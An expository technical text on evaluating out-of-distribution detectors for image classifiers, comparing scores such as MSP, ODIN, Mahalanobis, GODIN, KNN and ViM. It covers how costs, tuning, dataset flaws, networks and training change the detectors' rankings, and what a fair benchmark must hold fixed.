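Percentages make it hard to weigh a lower FPR95 against a lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and performs as in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, with the unfamiliar images drawn equally from the four OOD datasets. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so every detector rejects 5,000 of them. The other counts differ:

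| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted | Unfamiliar images caught | Share of alarms that are justified | Familiar images accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 8,743 | 1,257 | 20% | 23,674 |
| GODIN | 6,607 | 3,393 | 40% | 28,092 |
| MSP | 6,695 | 3,305 | 40% | 23,674 |
| ODIN | 5,648 | 4,352 | 47% | 23,674 |
| KNN | 5,468 | 4,532 | 48% | 23,674 |

The counts in the last column are based on the assumption that a detector rejects correctly and wrongly labelled images equally often. The ordinary network is 75.08% accurate, so it mislabels 24,920 familiar images, and under this assumption 95% of them pass. The true counts are probably somewhat lower, because real detectors tend to reject more of the mislabelled images, as Liang and colleagues found for ODIN.

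Let $u$ be the cost of accepting an unfamiliar image and $w$ the cost of giving a familiar image a wrong label. The 5,000 false alarms are common to all detectors and cancel. Compared with the Mahalanobis score, GODIN accepts 2,136 fewer unfamiliar images and lets through about 4,418 more wrong labels. GODIN is the cheaper of the two if

$$2{,}136\,u > 4{,}418\,w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad u > 2.07\,w$$

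If missing an unfamiliar image is only as bad as assigning a wrong label, the Mahalanobis score is a better choice than GODIN, despite its very high FPR95. If it is ten times as bad, GODIN is clearly better. GODIN catches only 88 more unfamiliar images than MSP, so it would be the better of those two only if $u$ were more than 50 times $w$. KNN and ODIN make fewer errors of both kinds than GODIN, so they are better for this mixture of images however the errors are weighted.

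A different mixture of unfamiliar images can favor GODIN. If they all resembled those in Places, KNN would accept 7,815 of them and GODIN 6,370. GODIN would then have a lower total loss than KNN whenever $u$ exceeded about $3.1\,w$. ODIN would accept 6,789, so GODIN would have a lower loss than ODIN only if $u$ exceeded about $10.5\,w$. A developer who expects the unfamiliar images to be mostly scenes, and who considers accepting them far worse than assigning wrong labels, could therefore have a reason to retrain.

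Retraining for GODIN reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, which shifts the balance from the Mahalanobis score towards GODIN. For the same numbers of images, GODIN accepts 812 fewer unfamiliar images and about 542 more misclassified ones, so it has the lower total penalty when $u$ is above $0.67\,w$. If the two errors are weighted equally, GODIN is the better choice on CIFAR-10 and the Mahalanobis score is better on ImageNet.

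The cost of a false alarm, $r$, determines whether to use a detector at all. With KNN on ImageNet, 5,000 familiar images trigger alarms, but 1,246 of them would have received a wrong label anyway, and the detector catches 4,532 unfamiliar images. Compared with the ordinary classifier without any detector, KNN pays off if

$$4{,}532\,u + 1{,}246\,w > 5{,}000\,r$$

If $w$ and $r$ are equal, accepting an unfamiliar image must be at least 0.83 times as harmful as a false alarm. The minimum ratio is 2.4 for GODIN, whose lower accuracy counts against it, and 3.0 for the Mahalanobis score.

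All these thresholds depend on how common unfamiliar images are. With 1,000 of them instead of 10,000, each detector catches a tenth as many and still rejects 5,000 familiar images. The break-even thresholds rise tenfold, to about 8 for KNN, 24 for GODIN and 30 for the Mahalanobis score. The threshold at which GODIN overtakes the Mahalanobis score also rises tenfold, from about 2 to about 21 times the harm of a wrong label.

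## Why rankings change with the data, the network and the tuning

The ranking of detectors can change even when their formulas stay the same. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the AUROC of MSP, ODIN and a single-layer Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using a ResNet-34 and no tuning on OOD images. No method beat another on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 and ODIN on 12, and ODIN beat MSP on 14.

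Two artificial datasets in the same paper show how such reversals arise. Each has two classes of points in a plane, which a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule both label perfectly. In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. MSP rises with distance from the boundary, so it ranks every OOD point above every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray ID points lie near them. MSP has an AUROC of 100% here, but the distance score has only 32.5% because the OOD points are close to the stray ID points. Using the $k$-th nearest neighbour instead of the first would probably improve the distance score's AUROC if there are few stray points.

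### Tuning on the OOD data

Lee and colleagues tuned both ODIN and their own Mahalanobis detector separately for each OOD dataset. Hsu and colleagues set those results beside versions that use only ID images. The table shows the TNR at 95% TPR for DenseNets of the same design:

| ID data | OOD data | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
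| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% | 35.3% | 82.5% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 42.6% | 59.4% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 41.2% | 64.0% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 92.4% | 51.9% | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 96.2% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% |

OOD tuning can change how detectors rank. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, tuning lowers FPR95 from 64.7% to 29.4% for ODIN and from 56.7% to 17.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. DeConf-C, which uses no OOD tuning, has an FPR95 of 23.0%, so it beats the untuned Mahalanobis detector but not the tuned one.

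The tuned and untuned versions differ in more than access to OOD images. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned results from Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own networks. The untuned versions also replace the settings fitted to each OOD dataset with a fixed temperature for ODIN, equal layer weights for the Mahalanobis detector and a single step size for each detector.

ODIN's results on the resized images show that these other differences matter. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the version tuned only on ID data detected 17 percentage points more of the Tiny ImageNet images and 23 points more of the LSUN images than the original, and a lack of OOD data can't explain that improvement. A larger step size may have helped, since the original search stopped at 0.004 and the ID-only search went up to 0.08. Another possible cause is that the networks were trained separately.

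Tajwar and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 11 of the 16 pairs when both could use OOD samples for tuning, and on 12 without them. Their single-layer version of the Mahalanobis score has no layer weights to learn, which may be why tuning changed the ranking so little. But win counts don't measure how much each score improved.

Tuning can also make a method quite different from its usual default. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) searched for ODIN's best settings on three kinds of network, with three training runs each. All nine searches chose a step size of 0.0014 and a temperature of 1, rather than the usual 1,000. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary photographs and digits as OOD data, ODIN had an FPR95 of 27.2%, compared with 62.7% for MSP. The entire gain came from the input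 step, because a temperature of 1 leaves the softmax unchanged.

### Flaws in the test images

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets. Some common choices are flawed. For example, the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images have visible artefacts, and the cropped ones have black borders.

These flaws can change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. In Hsu and colleagues' untuned test on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector caught 19 percentage points more of the resized LSUN images than ODIN did, but 21 points fewer of the cropped ones. Both versions come from the same collection of scene photographs, but cropping also changes what an image shows, so the artefacts may not be the only cause of the reversal.

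An OOD dataset may also contain images of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 such images from Places365 for their CIFAR tests, and others from Tiny ImageNet. Some older OOD datasets for ImageNet have the same defect, which is why NINCO was created.

Suppose a share $c$ of an OOD dataset really belongs to known classes. If a detector accepts a share $F$ of the true OOD images and a share $A$ of the mislabelled ones, its measured FPR95 is

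$$(1-c)\,F + c\,A$$

If the mislabelled images are typical of their classes, every detector accepts about 95% of them. Contamination then raises all the figures and narrows the gaps between detectors, but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change if the mislabelled images are unusual, for example because the known object is small or half hidden.

If $c = 10\%$ of the images labelled OOD are actually in-distribution, a detector that accepts 20% of the true OOD images and 95% of the mislabelled ones has a measured FPR95 of 27.5%. A second detector that accepts 24% of the true OOD images and only 50% of the mislabelled ones has a measured FPR95 of 26.6%. The second detector looks better, although it accepts more true OOD images and wrongly rejects more in-distribution ones.

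A dataset can also be biased against a particular score. Zhang and colleagues exclude ImageNet-O because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 with MSP fails to flag as out-of-distribution. This helps explain why softmax entropy did no better than chance on ImageNet-O in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. If a density score beats a softmax score on this dataset, that is therefore weak evidence that it would do so on other images.

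### New classes and new styles

The DomainNet test of Hsu and colleagues separates these two changes, which most benchmarks mix. The ID data are photographs, and none of the methods used OOD images for tuning. The table gives AUROCs:

| OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
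| Infographics, known classes | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Quick doodles, known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Quick doodles, new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

MSP ranks first on photographs of new classes but third on doodles of known ones. Whether a doodle shows a known or a new class makes little difference to any of the four methods' results. ODIN and DeConf-C evidently respond much more to the doodles' style than to their subject.

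The average over such a benchmark depends on how many styles it includes. Over the seven DomainNet test sets, excluding the noise images, DeConf-C averages 88.2% and MSP 79.1%. Six of the seven involve a change of style, and MSP leads by five points on the one that doesn't.

The Mahalanobis detector is close to chance on photographs of new classes and almost perfect on noise. On doodles of known classes, its AUROC is 67.4%, but its FPR95 is 96.6%, slightly worse than the 95% expected from guessing. It usually scores an in-distribution photograph above a doodle, but the lowest-scoring 5% of these photographs score below nearly all the doodles. Weighting the layers equally may be part of the reason. In OpenOOD too, the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer one.

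The ranking also changes in the full-spectrum tests of Zhang and colleagues, where restyled images of known classes count as ID. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, counting them as ID lowers MSP's AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% and GradNorm's from 73.0% to 62.7%, so GradNorm overtakes MSP even though the OOD images are the same.

### The classifier's own training data

Tajwar and colleagues repeated their comparison with only 10% of each training set. ODIN beat the Mahalanobis score on 13 of the 16 pairs, up from four with the full training sets, and MSP beat it on nine, up from two. They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate, and the reduced CIFAR-10 training set has only 5,000 images.

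To avoid the covariance matrix, they propose a score called POD. It takes $M$ training features $z_{cj}$ from each class, averages the squared Euclidean distances to them, and uses the class with the smallest average. With $\bar z_c$ as the mean of those features, the average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \|z - z_{cj}\|^2 = \|z-\bar z_c\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \|z_{cj}-\bar z_c\|^2$$

POD is therefore the squared distance to a class mean plus a penalty for widely spread classes. It beat the Mahalanobis score on ten pairs with the small training sets, but on only four with the full ones.

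Hsu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10: the Mahalanobis detector needed the fewest images. Their version adds up scores from several layers, and the earlier layers have fewer channels, so their covariance matrices are easier to estimate. They also tested on noise and resized images, which this detector detects easily.

The choice of ID dataset can reverse a ranking as well. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained one ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes of scenes from Places, with the same training settings. They tested each network on images from the other dataset and on the classes they had held back from its own. The AUROCs were:

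| Score | ImageNet network, other dataset | ImageNet network, held-back classes | Places network, other dataset | Places network, held-back classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.3% | 78.5% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 90.6% | 85.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 59.2% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

ODIN scores 31 points higher than the Mahalanobis method when an ImageNet classifier is used to detect scenes, but 19 points lower when a scene classifier is used to detect ImageNet objects. Roady and colleagues link the weak results of output-based scores on Places to the classifier's low accuracy, 55.1% compared with 78.0% on ImageNet. A scene classifier may often split its probability between similar rooms or landscapes, which lowers its confidence on familiar images. ODIN's settings could also have contributed, since they were tuned on Gaussian noise and may not suit photographs.

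### The network and its training

The training objective alone can have a large effect. In another experiment, Roady and colleagues trained the ImageNet network with Places photographs as background examples that belong to no class. ODIN's AUROC on Places rose from 90.6% to 95.7%, while the Mahalanobis score's fell from 59.2% to 40.3%. The training loss pushes background features towards zero, and Müller and Hein later showed that very short features can receive Mahalanobis scores typical of familiar data, which would explain the below-chance result. ODIN's gain on Places is weaker evidence of a general improvement because the background and test images came from the same dataset. On the held-back ImageNet classes, its AUROC rose by only 0.4 points.

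In a November 2025 benchmark, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier systematically varied the network, its training and the data. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch with three training methods and also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using four ID datasets and five random seeds per combination. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by measuring distances between images in CLIP's feature space. SVHN was in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

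Their analysis ranks 22 scores in every setting, tests whether the average ranks differ, and then identifies which scores are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. They did not adjust the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons, which makes false differences more likely, so inclusion in a leading group is more reliable than exclusion from it.

With VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit led on near-OOD data. Scores based on feature geometry led on far-OOD data, including fDBD, which measures a feature's distance from the decision boundaries. With the transformer, the leaders in every OOD group included scores that measure how much of a feature lies outside the main subspace of the training data. Neither Mahalanobis score was regularly among the leaders. However, training VGG-13 with Deep Gamblers, which lets the network abstain for a penalty, brought the ordinary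 Mahalanobis score into some of the leading far-OOD groups.

Neural collapse is a possible explanation. In the VGG-13 networks, the class weights of the last layer nearly matched the class means, with an average mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13 depending on the ID dataset, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. Networks with similar geometry also tended to rank the 22 scores similarly, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. These are only associations, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not directly vary the degree of collapse to test for a causal effect.

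The study also used eight measures of collapse to predict which scores would work well on a new network, without using any OOD data. A predictor trained on VGG-13 produced a shortlist of scores for each ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest single fixed score did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% on near-OOD data and 80% on far-OOD data.

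That comparison favours the predictor, because each shortlist contains about eight scores and only the best one counts. The reduction was about 36% on near-OOD and mid-OOD data and 65% on far-OOD data when compared with random shortlists of the same size. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's. The test data also include the flawed resized LSUN images.

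The plankton benchmark gives a clear picture of how much depends on the network. Han and colleagues took 54 classes of plankton from Daya Bay as ID data, 26 related classes as near-OOD data, and 12 classes of bubbles, particles and body fragments as far-OOD data. They trained nine networks from scratch and tested 22 post-hoc scores on them. The table compares FPR95 on a ResNet-18 with FPR95 on the network that suited each score best:

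| Score | Near-OOD, ResNet-18 | Near-OOD, best network | Bubbles and particles, ResNet-18 | Bubbles and particles, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.4% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 37.3% |
| KNN | 34.9% | 32.9% | 33.7% | 28.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 75.0% | 44.6% | 48.0% | 21.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 64.0% | 31.5% | 44.8% | 35.9% |
| ViM | 56.2% | 23.1% | 30.6% | 13.8% |

Han and colleagues conclude that ViM is the best method overall, but on near-OOD data its ranking depends on the network. With the ResNet-18, ViM does worse than both MSP and KNN. The Mahalanobis score also does worse than KNN on bubbles and particles with the ResNet-18, but does better when each score has its best network. KNN and MSP vary much less between networks. Choosing the best network from the test results makes the best-network figures somewhat optimistic, especially for scores that vary a lot between networks.

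Classification accuracy doesn't explain these changes. The Mahalanobis score worked best on a DenseNet-169 with an accuracy of 95.9%, only half a point above the ResNet-18. However, Han and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to detect near-OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and AUROC. The correlation was 0.61 for bubbles and particles, and only 0.25 for unrelated photographs and digits, which was not significant.

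These correlations cover five scores on only four networks. One of the four, a vision transformer, is about 90.5% accurate, far below the 95% to 96% of the others. The correlations may therefore reflect the difference between a transformer trained from scratch and convolutional networks as much as accuracy itself. The ImageNet-1K results of Zhang and colleagues support this caution, because their two transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in OOD detection. The relative Mahalanobis score worked much better on the transformers, while ReAct, one of the best methods on the ResNet-50, did much worse on them.

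Training can change how detectors compare even when the architecture stays the same. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Krumpl and others tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, and no detector was best for every network. Similarly, fine-tuning the language model BERT erased the relative Mahalanobis score's large lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis score in Ren and colleagues' CLINC test.

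### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison of post-hoc scores uses the same trained weights, image preparation and layer. The conflicting results for EVA02-L showed that naming the model is not enough. A method such as GODIN needs its own weights, so a fair comparison instead matches the training data, augmentation and training length.

Every method should also have the same validation images and a comparable search for its settings. If the validation set includes OOD images, their classes must not appear in the test set. The network is also a setting, so it should either be the same for all methods or be chosen using validation data. Reporting results separately for each network would show how consistent a ranking is across networks.

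Methods need to be compared on the same OOD image files, free of resizing artefacts and known classes, and the comparison must state whether a new style counts as OOD. It should average near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and do the same for new classes and new styles. Otherwise the ranking depends partly on how many datasets of each kind are included.

Comparisons must also use the same threshold rule, because changing it can reverse the ranking. On near-OOD plankton with the ResNet-18, MSP does better when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, accepting 38.4% of OOD images compared with 64.0% for the relative Mahalanobis score. When the threshold rejects 95% of OOD images, the relative score does better, rejecting 18.9% of ID images compared with 21.3% for MSP.

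Confirming a small difference between methods requires several training runs. In OpenOOD's near-OOD test on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC is 1.3 points higher than ODIN's, but it has a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs.
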